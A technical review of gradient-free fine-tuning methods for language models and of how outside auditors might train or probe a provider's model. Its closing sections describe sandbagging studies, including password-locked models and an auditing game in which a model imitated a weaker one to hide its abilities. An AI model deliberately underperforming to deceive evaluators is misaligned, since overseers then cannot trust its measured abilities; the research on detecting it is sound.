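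GRZO, a method from Tan and colleagues, is designed to get more information from each step without adding forward passes. MeZO perturbs the model in the same direction for every example in a batch. GRZO instead draws one random matrix per layer and flips the signs of a different random set of rows and columns for each example, so a batch of 16 tests 16 directions in two passes. It then divides each example's loss difference by the standard deviation across the batch, a step borrowed from GRPO.

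This helps more when the examples' gradients point in similar directions. If c is the gradients' average cosine similarity (1 if they all point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated), a batch of B examples is equivalent to about cB + 1 − c independent directions. For 16 examples and c = 0.1, that is only 2.5. GRZO uses 0.5% more memory than inference and 23% more time per step than MeZO. It diverged with batches of four and was unstable with eight.

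On nine tasks with Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, GRZO averaged 78.6, FZOO 76.5 and MeZO 75.6. But the FZOO paper by Dang and colleagues reports a higher FZOO average of 77.6 on the same tasks. The two papers list identical MeZO scores on all nine tasks, so their FZOO scores should be comparable. With the higher FZOO scores, GRZO's remaining lead comes almost entirely from DROP, and both methods average 80.2 or 80.3 on the other eight tasks. GRZO uses two forward passes per step, while FZOO uses nine.

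Gradient training remained well ahead on this model, at 84.7 for full fine-tuning with Adam and 80.6 for LoRA. On RoBERTa-large with 512 training examples per class, the fine-tuning scores that Malladi and colleagues reported are also higher than GRZO's on all six tasks, averaging 83.8 against 81.1. The GRZO paper shows GRZO beating fine-tuning on all six tasks in this setting, but the fine-tuning scores it uses are identical to those that Malladi and colleagues reported for 16 examples per class.

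### Whether adaptive step sizes help

Adam usually beats plain gradient descent on language models because it adjusts each weight's step using that weight's past gradients. Several groups have therefore built Adam-style versions of MeZO. Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, argue that a gradient-free estimate contains too little information about individual weights for per-weight adjustment to work.

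With one normally distributed direction, the squared estimate for weight i averages ‖∇L‖² + 2(∂L/∂θᵢ)². The first term, the squared length of the whole gradient, is the same for every weight. In the worked example, where the gradient is (2, 6), the two averages are 48 and 112, so Adam would still scale the two weights' updates differently. With millions of weights, the shared term is usually far larger than 2(∂L/∂θᵢ)² for any single weight. Adam then stores a separate running average of the squared estimates for each weight, but these averages all converge to nearly the same number.

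The MEAZO paper compares plain MeZO with an Adam-style version, tuning the step size separately for each. Across three tasks and three models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights, all with LoRA, the two methods always finished within one point of each other. Plain MeZO was more sensitive to a badly chosen step size, especially one that was too large. MEAZO adds little overhead to plain MeZO and is as tolerant as the Adam-style version, because it scales all the steps by a single running average of the squared projected gradient. The paper leaves full fine-tuning to future work.

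*AdaMeZO* (2026) comes to a different conclusion. Its Adam-style method recomputes past gradients instead of storing them. On test functions with two variables, the method finds the optimum, while MeZO does not in the same number of steps. This is consistent with Dbouk and colleagues, who also find that adaptivity helps when there are few dimensions. *AdaMeZO* also reports a benefit on language models, which is harder to reconcile with their results. Unequal tuning may explain such differences. Malladi and colleagues' own Adam version did better than plain MeZO on some tasks and worse on others, and they had tried five step sizes for it but only three for plain MeZO.

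MeZO can also fail outright. *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (2026) adapted it to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. In two settings, all three runs started with some correct answers and ended with none. The paper suggests noisy updates, weak rewards and sensitivity to the step size as possible causes, but does not test them separately.

### Running the steps inside an inference engine

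MeZO rewrites every weight four times per step, which can take longer than the forward passes. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, found that 18 of 22 later methods with public code descend from MeZO's original program, so many of them have the same overhead. Their system, Infer-ZO, leaves the weights unchanged. It builds each perturbation from two thin matrices, U and V, whose product UVᵀ has the same shape as the weight matrix. Inference engines can already apply such pairs during a forward pass, because LoRA adapters have the same form. Infer-ZO can therefore submit each loss measurement to vLLM, a widely used inference engine, as an ordinary request with a small adapter attached.

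The updates stay in this compact form too. While V stays fixed, the sum of the updates is the sum of their U matrices times Vᵀ. With matrices two columns wide and a new V every 500 steps, a run of 20,000 steps produces 40 pairs, which together are 80 columns wide. The system can store all 40 pairs alongside the frozen model.

On Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the conventional method took 911 milliseconds per step. Low-rank perturbations cut this to 516, and also postponing the writes to the weights cut it to 304. Running the measurements as inference requests then cut it to 205, and skipping the blank padding that evens out text lengths cut it to 98. A full training step took 92.99 milliseconds and the same inference work without training took 91.93, so training added 1.16%. Across 15 models with 350 million to 32 billion weights, this overhead ranged from 1.63% to 10.23%, and it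 was at most about 5% for models with 6.7 billion weights or more. At the Qwen3-14B speed, 20,000 steps on short sentiment examples would take about half an hour.

Because the base model never changes, the same engine can train and answer users at the same time, which also makes the training harder to tell from ordinary use. When the engine ran training in the background on Qwen3-8B, throughput for both users' requests and the background work stayed within 1–3% of its level with ordinary inference in the background.

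The speed tests cover much larger models than most of the learning tests. Li and Ding checked learning mainly on OPT-1.3B, where Infer-ZO reached 91.4% on sentiment after 20,000 steps and LoZO, the low-rank method it reproduces, reached 91.1%. Infer-ZO speeds up each step but does not improve the gradient estimates.

The main remaining burden is therefore the number of forward passes. In the OPT-13B experiments, MeZO ran 20,000 steps of two passes on 16 examples each, or 640,000 passes over single examples. Adam ran 625 steps on eight examples each, equivalent to 20,000 passes if each step counts as four passes per example. By this count, MeZO did 32 times as much computation, and an inference engine with no overhead would not change that. As of October 2026, *Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* still says that noisy gradient estimates limit how fast these methods converge.

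## Training with populations of perturbed models

MeZO tests one random direction per step and takes thousands of small, noisy steps. Evolution strategies (ES) score a population of randomly perturbed copies of the model at each step, then move the weights towards the copies that did better. The copies can run on separate machines, so a trainer with many machines gets a less noisy update in about the same time.

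These methods date from the 1960s, but they entered deep learning mainly through Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they trained networks on games and control tasks and got results comparable to reinforcement learning. For years afterwards, researchers mostly applied evolution strategies to networks with at most a few million weights, because they expected random search over billions of weights to fail.

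### One step of an evolution strategy

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* applied ES to all the weights of language models with up to 14 billion weights. The trainer chooses a population size N, a noise size σ and a step size α. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Draw N random seeds, one for each copy of the model.
2. For each copy, generate a list of normally distributed noise ε from its seed and add σε to the weights θ.
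3. Run the perturbed copy on a set of problems and record its average reward, R.
4. Generate the same noise again and subtract it, which restores the weights.
5. Normalise the scores: subtract the population's mean from each R and divide by the standard deviation, giving Z.
6. Update the weights by θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zε, where the sum runs over all the copies.

Suppose the earlier model has its two weights at (1, 1) and its score is minus the loss. With σ = 0.1, the noise lists (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give scores of −3.64, −4.44, −4.84 and −3.24, which normalise to about +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 and +1.26. Weighting each noise list by its normalised score and averaging gives (−0.32, −0.95), which points exactly opposite to the gradient of the loss, (2, 6). The match is exact because these four directions cover the plane evenly, which random draws do only on average.

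ES uses every copy's score to update the weights, rather than keeping only the best copy. A copy that scores below average pushes the weights away from its noise as strongly as a copy equally far above average pulls them towards its own. ES normalises the scores in the same way that GRPO does for a group of answers, and it has the same weakness, which is that it learns nothing if every copy gets the same score.

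As with the two-sided estimate, the quantity that improves is a smoothed score, J(θ), which is the average of R(θ + σε) over a cloud of models centred on the current one. Its gradient is

∇J = (1/σ) · average of ε R(θ + σε)

Step 6 estimates this gradient from N draws, apart from a scale factor that the normalisation and the step size absorb.

J has a slope even where R is flat. Suppose a model has a single weight and passes a test only if that weight is above 0. At a weight of −0.5σ, the model and all models very close to it fail, so R is flat there. But about 31% of the cloud centred on that weight lies above 0 and passes. Moving the centre up raises that share, so the score-weighted average of the noise tends to be positive.

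### Noise in the weights and noise in the tokens

GRPO also learns by comparing random variations, but it creates them by sampling the tokens of each answer while the weights stay fixed. A 1,000-token answer involves 1,000 random choices, and a single reward at the end does not show which of them mattered. ES perturbs the weights once, before the answer begins. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, each perturbed copy then always chooses its most probable token, so any difference between two copies' scores comes from their weights.

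Reinforcement learning has its own advantage, because backpropagation calculates how every weight affected the probability of every sampled token, while ES gets only one score per perturbed copy of the model. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* cites a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues, which found that the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of weights when searching over weights, as ES does, and with the fourth power of the task's length when searching over actions, as reinforcement learning does. This suggests that ES should compare better with reinforcement learning as answers get longer and worse as models get larger.

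*Evolution Strategies at Scale* proposes that ES works on large models because averaging over many perturbed models smooths a jagged reward, but it presents this as a hypothesis without direct evidence. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if the noise scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows, the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient, so smoothing no longer makes a difference. With pass-or-fail rewards, the ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere, so σ has to be large enough to change some answers. Because the theorem describes the limit of large d, it does not settle how much smoothing contributed in experiments with a particular model and σ.

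### Countdown, and a replication that disagrees

The main test in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* was Countdown, a task in which the model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, the model could make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by writing 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. ES trained seven models for 500 steps on 200 problems, with a population of 30 and the same settings for every model. The rival methods, which could generate the same total number of answers, were GRPO, Dr.GRPO (a variant that does not divide by the group's standard deviation) and PPO (an older method that usually trains a second network to predict rewards).

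ES had the highest accuracy on all seven models. Its largest lead was on Qwen-2.5-3B, which scored 10.0% before training, 60.5% after ES and 43.8% after Dr.GRPO, the best of the other methods. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B the lead was less than one percentage point.

The competing methods' scores depended heavily on the software. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached about 14% in one implementation and 27.8% in another, the VERL library. The paper's appendix describes a search for good settings for the weaker implementation but default settings for VERL, so further tuning might have narrowed the gap between GRPO and the perturbation method.

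Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), using the original ES code and VERL's GRPO. They tested two models on four tasks, again with a population of 30 and 200 training examples per task. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight model-task combinations, usually by three or four points. ES did better only on grade-school maths problems with Llama-3.2-1B, by 55.2% to 53.8%. The paper's title refers to another drawback of ES, the loss of abilities the model had before.

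| Countdown accuracy (%) | ES, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* | GRPO (VERL), same paper | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO (VERL), same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 27.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

Abdi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from differences in GRPO implementation, settings or evaluation. The evaluations do differ. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports accuracy on 2,000 separate test problems after a fixed amount of training. The Berkeley figures are each run's peak accuracy on validation problems, which raises the scores of both methods and favours the one whose accuracy fluctuates more.

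But evaluation alone is unlikely to explain the Llama result, where ES scored about the same in both papers while GRPO scored more than twice as high at Berkeley. The Berkeley runs show that GRPO can do much better than the original comparison suggested. A trainer who can run a well-tuned GRPO has no clear reason to switch to ES on accuracy alone.

The comparison on harder maths is less controlled. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems and compared it with three published models that other groups had trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr.GRPO, one of them on different data. ES improved the base model on all five test sets and was competitive with the other three models. For two kinds of puzzle, the paper gives only scores before and after ES. A 14-billion-weight model went from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract pattern puzzles, and a 3-billion-weight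 model went from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

A population of 30 tests only 30 directions in a space with billions of dimensions. Earlier ES work used far larger populations on far smaller networks. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* puts those populations at 10,000 or more, although Sarkar and colleagues give 1,440 as the largest population in the 2017 OpenAI work.

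Random perturbations often move a model some way in a useful direction. The part of a perturbation that lies along any fixed direction in weight space follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many weights the model has. So about half of the perturbed copies move the right way, and the one that moves furthest out of 30 typically goes about 2σ. Every copy also moves in billions of other directions, but this does little harm if the score barely depends on most of them, as the effective-rank argument claims for pretrained models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* suggests a similar explanation for its small populations and leaves the question to future work.

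Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested the idea without any gradual training. They randomly perturbed many copies of a pretrained model, kept those that scored best on a task and combined their answers by vote. On large models, this was competitive with PPO, GRPO and ES. Random perturbations often improved large, well-pretrained models on a particular task, but very rarely improved small ones. A plausible reason is that pretraining has already built many of the abilities these tasks need, and a small random change can be enough to bring one out.

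Guessing and selecting also favors copies that score well by luck. If 30 equally good copies each answered half of 200 problems correctly on average, with independent errors, the best would be expected to score about 57%. Only a test on new problems can show whether the selected copies are really better.

### Cheaper noise and larger populations

Dense noise, which perturbs every weight separately in each copy of the model, makes a large population slow to run. A GPU works efficiently when it loads a weight matrix once and multiplies many inputs by it. With dense noise, every copy needs its own version of the matrix, so the GPU spends much of its time loading matrices. Earlier work on language models therefore tested few copies, each on hundreds of answers.

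Sarkar and colleagues designed EGGROLL to avoid this problem. It builds the noise for each matrix from two thin random matrices, E = ABᵀ/√r, where r is the number of columns in A and B and can be as low as one. For a layer with weights W and input x, the perturbed output is

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx)

All the copies use the same W, so the chip can compute Wx for all of them in one efficient multiplication and then add each copy's small correction. Infer-ZO uses the same structure for MeZO-style steps. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank-one noise takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of plain inference and was about a hundred times faster than dense ES at large populations. The update does not have to be low-rank, because it adds many different perturbations.

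A 1.5-billion-weight RWKV-7 model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO in the same time on the same GPU. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. The choice of model helped EGGROLL because RWKV-7 is a recurrent network whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text, which leaves room for more copies. On Qwen models, which are transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

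The largest model in the paper had 14 billion weights, too many to train with GRPO and Adam on the available hardware. Twelve hours of EGGROLL on 32 GPUs raised its accuracy from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 edition. On another competition, HMMT, its accuracy rose only from 11% to 13%. Each year's AIME has just 30 problems, so a few lucky answers can noticeably change the AIME scores.

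*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, September 2026) shows that the average update from rank-one noise differs from the gradient of the smoothed score. In one constructed example, rank-one updates move away from a peak in the score, while rank-two updates move toward it. The difference vanishes when the score is a quadratic function of the weights, so it should matter little if the perturbations are small enough for a quadratic to approximate the score well.

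Low-rank noise gives gradient estimates almost as precise as dense noise does. For a matrix of m rows and n columns, an estimate from one dense random direction has a variance of mn + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. Rank-r noise adds 2(m + n + 1)/r to that factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the factor is nearly 17 million with dense noise, and rank-one noise raises it by 0.098%.

EGGROLL tests each direction with both signs, as MeZO does. Kaya and Hashemi also introduced a version, LOO-ROLL, that tests only one sign and compares each copy's score with the average score of all the other copies. The curvature terms that a two-sided test cancels instead average out over random directions, so the expected update is the same. The saved run can test another direction. With equal compute, this halved the mean squared error of the estimate in transformer blocks. In 14 fine-tuning comparisons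 with equal training time, LOO-ROLL was significantly better in 11, or nine after correction for multiple tests, and EGGROLL in none. On grade-school maths, the gain was 14.1 percentage points for an 8-billion-weight model and 7.9 points for a 14-billion-weight one.

### Pretraining without backpropagation

Pretraining starts from random weights, so there are no nearly competent models close by to search. Sarkar and colleagues compensated by using very large populations. They trained a small recurrent network, with six layers of 256 units each, to predict text one character at a time. All its weights are 8-bit integers, and it has no activation functions, the nonlinear steps that networks normally apply between layers. Its only nonlinearity comes from clipping values that exceed the 8-bit range.

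With a population of 1,048,576, the network's test loss fell to 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer of the same depth and width reached 3.58 when trained by backpropagation with the same batch size. The ES run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The baseline was also weak, because it used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and language models normally need Adam to train well. A population of two, comparable to MeZO, did much worse on the same data. So a very large population can replace backpropagation for a very small model, but few trainers would use that much compute.

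*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, October 2026) reduced the compute required by perturbing activations instead of weights. It builds on an older idea called node perturbation. A layer's weight update, ΔXᵀ, depends only on the layer's input X and the gradient Δ of the loss with respect to its output Y. The forward pass already produces X, and adding random noise to Y and measuring how the loss changes gives an estimate of Δ. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but only 1,000 outputs per token, so there are far fewer values to estimate.

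Dust draws separate noise for every token, so one forward pass over thousands of tokens tests thousands of perturbations. It then weights each perturbation by how much that perturbation lowered the loss. Noise at one token can also affect the predictions at later tokens, so it is hard to tell which perturbation lowered the loss. To address this, Dust uses different token-level rewards for different types of layer and limits interference between the parts it perturbs.

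With large populations, Dust matched backpropagation in some settings and beat it in others, but it used substantially more compute. The largest model, with 243 million weights, outperformed one 120 times smaller for most population sizes. Dust's gradient estimates stayed well aligned with backpropagation's at every scale tested, up to one billion training tokens. Dahal and colleagues estimate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL. The estimate relies on extrapolation and uses a transformer version of EGGROLL, whereas Sarkar and colleagues had pretrained a recurrent network.

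Whether Dust rivals backpropagation also depends on the optimiser. Q Labs, which developed Dust, announced an open contest based on it in *Noise* (2026). The announcement reports that Dust matches backpropagation when both use plain SGD but falls behind when both use AdamW, a version of Adam that is standard for language models.

Every entrant in the contest trains the same transformer, with 37.7 million weights, on the same 10 million tokens of web text, without any backward pass. In ten days, entrants cut the time needed to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds. Part of the speedup came from splitting the work among GPUs and writing faster low-level code. The lowest loss after one pass through the data fell from 4.167 to 3.676, below the 3.769 reached by backpropagation with Adam. Backpropagation with the winning entry's own optimiser still reaches a lower loss.

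One of the main advances was to replace the random population with a complete set of perpendicular patterns of +1 and −1. Cycling through these patterns measures the effect of every neuron at every token. This is similar to measuring each slope in turn, which is impractical for billions of weights but feasible for the activations of a small model. Q Labs notes that most records refined the previous one for this single setting, and expects larger models to need more fundamental changes.

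Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, still perturbed weights but divided the model into several separate recurrent networks, or experts, each trained on its own cluster of texts with its own loss. In a single model, the number of perturbations needed for a given level of noise and the compute needed for each forward pass both grow with the number of weights, so a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much compute per step. Dividing the model keeps noise in one expert from disturbing the measurement for another, so with N equal experts the relative variance falls to about 1/N.

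Two experts with 8.44 million weights in total reached a test loss of 1.76 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits) using about 150 GPU-hours. Single models trained with SPSA reached between 2.00 and 2.11, even with 16 times as many perturbations per step, and EGGROLL reached 2.21. However, the experts cannot learn shared features together. At a similar total size, 256 experts reached 1.68, only slightly better than the 1.71 for eight, and took about 60 times as much training compute. The method is also not purely gradient-free, because the output layer learned from an exact gradient during a short initial run.

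The sharding results suggest that larger models are harder to train this way, while Dust's larger models made better use of a given population. These findings are compatible because perturbing all the weights adds noise for every weight, and as layers get wider, the number of activations per token grows much more slowly than the number of weights.

### The scale reached so far

ES has successfully fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion weights, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* and in experiments by Sarkar and colleagues and by Kaya and Hashemi. MeZO, which uses two passes per step, has been used on models of up to 66 billion weights, with mixed results. Models of these sizes are useful to an organisation adapting an open model, but they are much smaller than the largest models now in use.

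Gradient-free pretraining is much further behind gradient-free fine-tuning. The largest model in these pretraining experiments is Dust's, with 243 million weights. Chaubard and colleagues cite another gradient-free method, KronZO, which was used to pretrain the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights. Dust's longest tests used one billion tokens, while open models such as Llama 3 were trained on trillions. An auditor therefore has good reason to consider that someone may have fine-tuned a mid-sized model without gradients, but little reason yet to suspect that anyone has pretrained a large one that way.

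## Training and auditing a model whose weights someone else holds

An outside safety team that cannot directly change the weights of a company's model can optimize the model's input instead, or ask the company to change the weights.

### Training only the prompt

A team that can only send prompts and read answers can still search for better prompts by trial and error. It writes several versions of a prompt, scores the answers to each, keeps the best version and varies it again. Casper and colleagues list gradient-free attacks, which search for inputs that make a model misbehave, among the techniques that need only black-box access. The feedback is coarse, though, because the team sees no improvement until an answer changes.

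Token probabilities give a finer score. If the interface also accepts embeddings, the team can tune a prompt made of numbers instead of words. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model substitutes for each token before the first layer. In the method that Sun and colleagues call black-box tuning, the user places 50 artificial embeddings in front of each text and adjusts their entries to lower the loss. Each embedding in RoBERTa-large has 1,024 entries, so the prompt contains 51,200 numbers. Sun and colleagues searched over only 500:

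p = p₀ + Az

Here p is the prompt, p₀ holds the embeddings of 50 randomly chosen tokens, A is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of 500 numbers. Only z changes during the search.

The search algorithm is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Each round has three steps:

1. Draw 20 candidates for z from a normal distribution.
2. Turn each candidate into a prompt, send it with all the training examples and compute the loss from the returned probabilities.
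3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the candidates with the lowest losses, and reshape the distribution so that similar steps become more likely.

The evolution strategies used on whole models add equally strong noise to every weight. CMA-ES instead learns which directions to explore further and stores what it learns in a matrix with one row and one column for each entry of z. The matrix holds 250,000 numbers when z has 500 entries, but would hold 2.6 billion if z had 51,200, which is one reason to keep z small.

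Sun and colleagues tested the method on seven language tasks with 16 labelled examples per class. Each run made 8,000 calls to the model over 400 rounds.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 59.4 |
| Handwritten prompt | 62.6 |
| Embedding prompt tuned with gradients | 63.5 |
| Black-box tuning | 73.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 78.9 |
| Embedding prompt tuned with gradients, pre-trained start on three tasks | 74.4 |
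| Black-box tuning, pre-trained start on three tasks | 83.9 |

The paper's claim that black-box tuning beats full fine-tuning holds only for the last row. In that row, the prompt for the three sentence-pair tasks had already been trained on MNLI, a public dataset of sentence pairs, while full fine-tuning had no such prior training. Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) also point out in *ESSA* that this line of work still relied on gradient-based pretraining. Without the training on MNLI, black-box tuning was well behind on some tasks, reaching 87.8% when sorting texts into 14 categories, against 98.0% for full fine-tuning.

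More surprisingly, black-box tuning did better than gradient training of the same kind of prompt. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient training overfits such small datasets. Black-box tuning may have been protected because it searched only a small random subspace. The best subspace had 200 dimensions for sentiment and 500 for news topics, neither the smallest nor the largest size they tried, and with 1,000 dimensions the prompt tended to generalise poorly. Using accuracy instead of the loss gave significantly worse results, so a team that sees only the model's answers should expect weaker results.

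*Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning* (2023) describes later variants that draw the matrix differently or replace CMA-ES with another evolution strategy. All of them need an interface that accepts embeddings, but customers of commercial models normally send text. They also leave the weights unchanged, so a tuned prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model could already produce for some input. It can't show whether a little extra training would restore a behaviour that the provider had trained away.

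### Steering training through the provider

Answering that question requires changing the weights. The provider could do this on the team's instructions, using the seeds and scores of a MeZO run. No published system appears to offer this to an outside auditor, so the exchange below is only a design.

The two sides first agree on the version of the model, the weights to perturb, the random generator, the perturbation size ε and the number of steps. The provider then makes a separate copy of the model for the audit. One step runs as follows:

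1. The team sends a batch of examples and a seed.
2. The provider generates the direction z from the seed, measures the loss of the audit copy at θ + εz and θ − εz, and restores the weights.
3. The provider returns the two losses, say 2.3012 and 2.2996.
4. The team divides their difference by 2ε. If ε is 0.001, the projected gradient is 0.8. The team multiplies this by its chosen step size, say 10⁻⁶, and sends back the result, 8 × 10⁻⁷.
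5. The provider generates z again, subtracts 8 × 10⁻⁷ times z from the audit copy's weights and confirms the step.

The team fine-tunes the audit copy without receiving its weights. Every few hundred steps, the team sends the copy test questions and reads its answers. When the audit ends, the provider deletes the copy.

If the team wants to keep its scoring rule private, it can ask for the perturbed models' answers instead of their losses and grade them itself, although the provider still sees the questions. Delays need not be a serious problem. The team can send each update together with the next seed, so each step takes one exchange. At a tenth of a second each, 20,000 exchanges add about 33 minutes. A team using an evolution strategy could send 30 seeds at once and finish in a few hundred exchanges.

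Much of this already works within one organisation. ESSA, by Korotyshova and colleagues, fine-tunes language models on many machines that need to exchange only seeds and rewards. It first trains LoRA adapters with gradients. It then breaks each adapter matrix into rotations and a list of stretching factors, called singular values, and uses CMA-ES to adjust the largest of these. In one comparison on grade-school maths, ESSA brought a 7-billion-weight model above 80% accuracy in under 25 minutes, while GRPO took more than 50 minutes to get close to that on the same number of GPUs. Because it searches over so few numbers, ESSA could also improve a model with 32 billion weights, more than any in the population experiments above. But every machine in ESSA belongs to the trainer and can hold the model, so the system does not have to hide the weights.

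A provider willing to apply updates could more simply fine-tune the model by backpropagation on the team's examples and let the team query the fine-tuned model. This also keeps the weights private, and it takes far fewer steps than seeded perturbation. Seeded perturbation is more attractive if the provider's machines can only run inference, or if the team's score has no usable gradient. It also gives the team control of every step. Either way, the team depends on the provider's honesty. To check the reported scores, it would need a record of the run that someone can replay.

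### What the scores reveal

Gradients could help an outsider reverse-engineer a model, so a provider might worry that thousands of scores would reveal as much as a gradient does. Each pair of losses gives one directional derivative, zᵀ∇L. The team can regenerate z from the seed, so each pair gives it one equation in the gradient's d unknown entries.

With k random directions, the team can work out only the part of the gradient that lies in the space those directions span. On average, this part contains k/d of the gradient's squared length, where d is the number of weights. For 5,000 directions and a model with 30 billion weights, that is about one six-millionth. By Liu and colleagues' count, a precise gradient would take about 30 billion evaluations. During training, the weights change after every step, so equations from different steps describe different gradients.

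This protection depends on the directions being random and spread over many weights. If the provider lets the team perturb only 500 numbers, as a low-dimensional method might, then 500 directions are enough to recover the whole gradient with respect to those numbers. If the team can design its own perturbations, it can change a single weight and measure that weight's derivative. The provider can prevent this by accepting only seeds and using a fixed generator to turn them into perturbations. The team could still try many seeds to find one that gives a direction it wants, but in billions of dimensions a random direction almost never comes close to a chosen one.

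An unusually low loss on a private document suggests that the model may have trained on it. The difference between the two losses doesn't reveal this, and it is all MeZO needs, so a careful provider would return only the difference and could add noise to it. *PACZero* (2026), a paper on private fine-tuning, explains that existing private gradient-free methods limit the size of each step's scalar, one number per direction, and add noise to it. One number is far less to protect than a full gradient, but the paper notes that these methods still sacrifice a lot of accuracy for privacy. Its own method releases only signs.

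The team knows every seed and every update, so it can compute the exact total change to the weights without knowing the weights themselves. If the audit brought back a dangerous behaviour, anyone with the list of seeds and updates who later obtained the original model could recreate the dangerous version, so the team should guard the list.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that audits that rely only on queries miss too much. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and ordinary test sets are unreliable at finding jailbreaks or backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Queries also pass through the whole system, so an auditor who gets a harmless answer cannot tell whether the model is safe or a filter blocked a harmful answer. Developers who know the tests can change the system's answers to them without fixing the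 underlying fault, and a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. A system's answer to a query indisputably comes from that system, whereas evidence from its code or data is less conclusive. Queries don't expose trade secrets, and the same test still works after the developer changes how it trains the model. Auditors can also run queries before release, and they are easy enough to repeat often.

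But Cen and Alur do not think black-box access is always enough. Auditors cannot learn from queries what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice, so auditors may also need token probabilities or related open models. To decide how much more access to give, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption (for example, that the system complies with the law) and sets acceptable rates of false alarms and missed violations. The auditor then asks for the evidence needed to achieve those rates.

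The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how much access to request by default, and less about whether queries have blind spots. The access an auditor needs depends largely on what they want to establish. An auditor who gets one harmful answer has proved that the system can give it, but getting a thousand harmless answers doesn't prove that it can't. The case for going beyond queries is much stronger when a model may be withholding an ability.

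Outside evaluators have mostly had to rely on querying models. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that went beyond black-box access and limited documentation. Brundage and colleagues reported that little had changed two years later. Provider-run perturbation and any test that involves fine-tuning would go well beyond querying.

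### Fine-tuning as a test for withheld ability

A model that conceals its abilities during an evaluation is sandbagging. To study this, researchers train models to do it. A password-locked model, for example, performs like a weaker model unless its prompt contains a certain password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often worked if answers could be scored.

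In those experiments the researchers knew which models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find this out for themselves. The UK AI Security Institute led the game, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, two of which had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had the weights and spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models without training them or using gradients. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train them.

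| Model | What it was | Suspicion before training | Suspicion after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one model in five correctly before training and two in five afterwards. The rules rewarded suspicion of at least 90% for sandbaggers and at most 50% for benign models, which probably made the figures more extreme.

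In the first phase, the auditors mainly tried different prompts and watched for unexpected gains. This misled them badly, because even apparently irrelevant prompts improved some of the benign models. They concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, down to the probabilities, so its mistakes looked natural. Probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations, flagged Cedar, but the auditors did not trust them enough to act on the result.

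In the second phase, the auditors trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single correct demonstration of a task from a stronger model, then kept the checkpoint that scored highest. This revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges and so failed to identify Oak, but a later test with one demonstration raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the right task therefore brought out the hidden ability of both sandbaggers.

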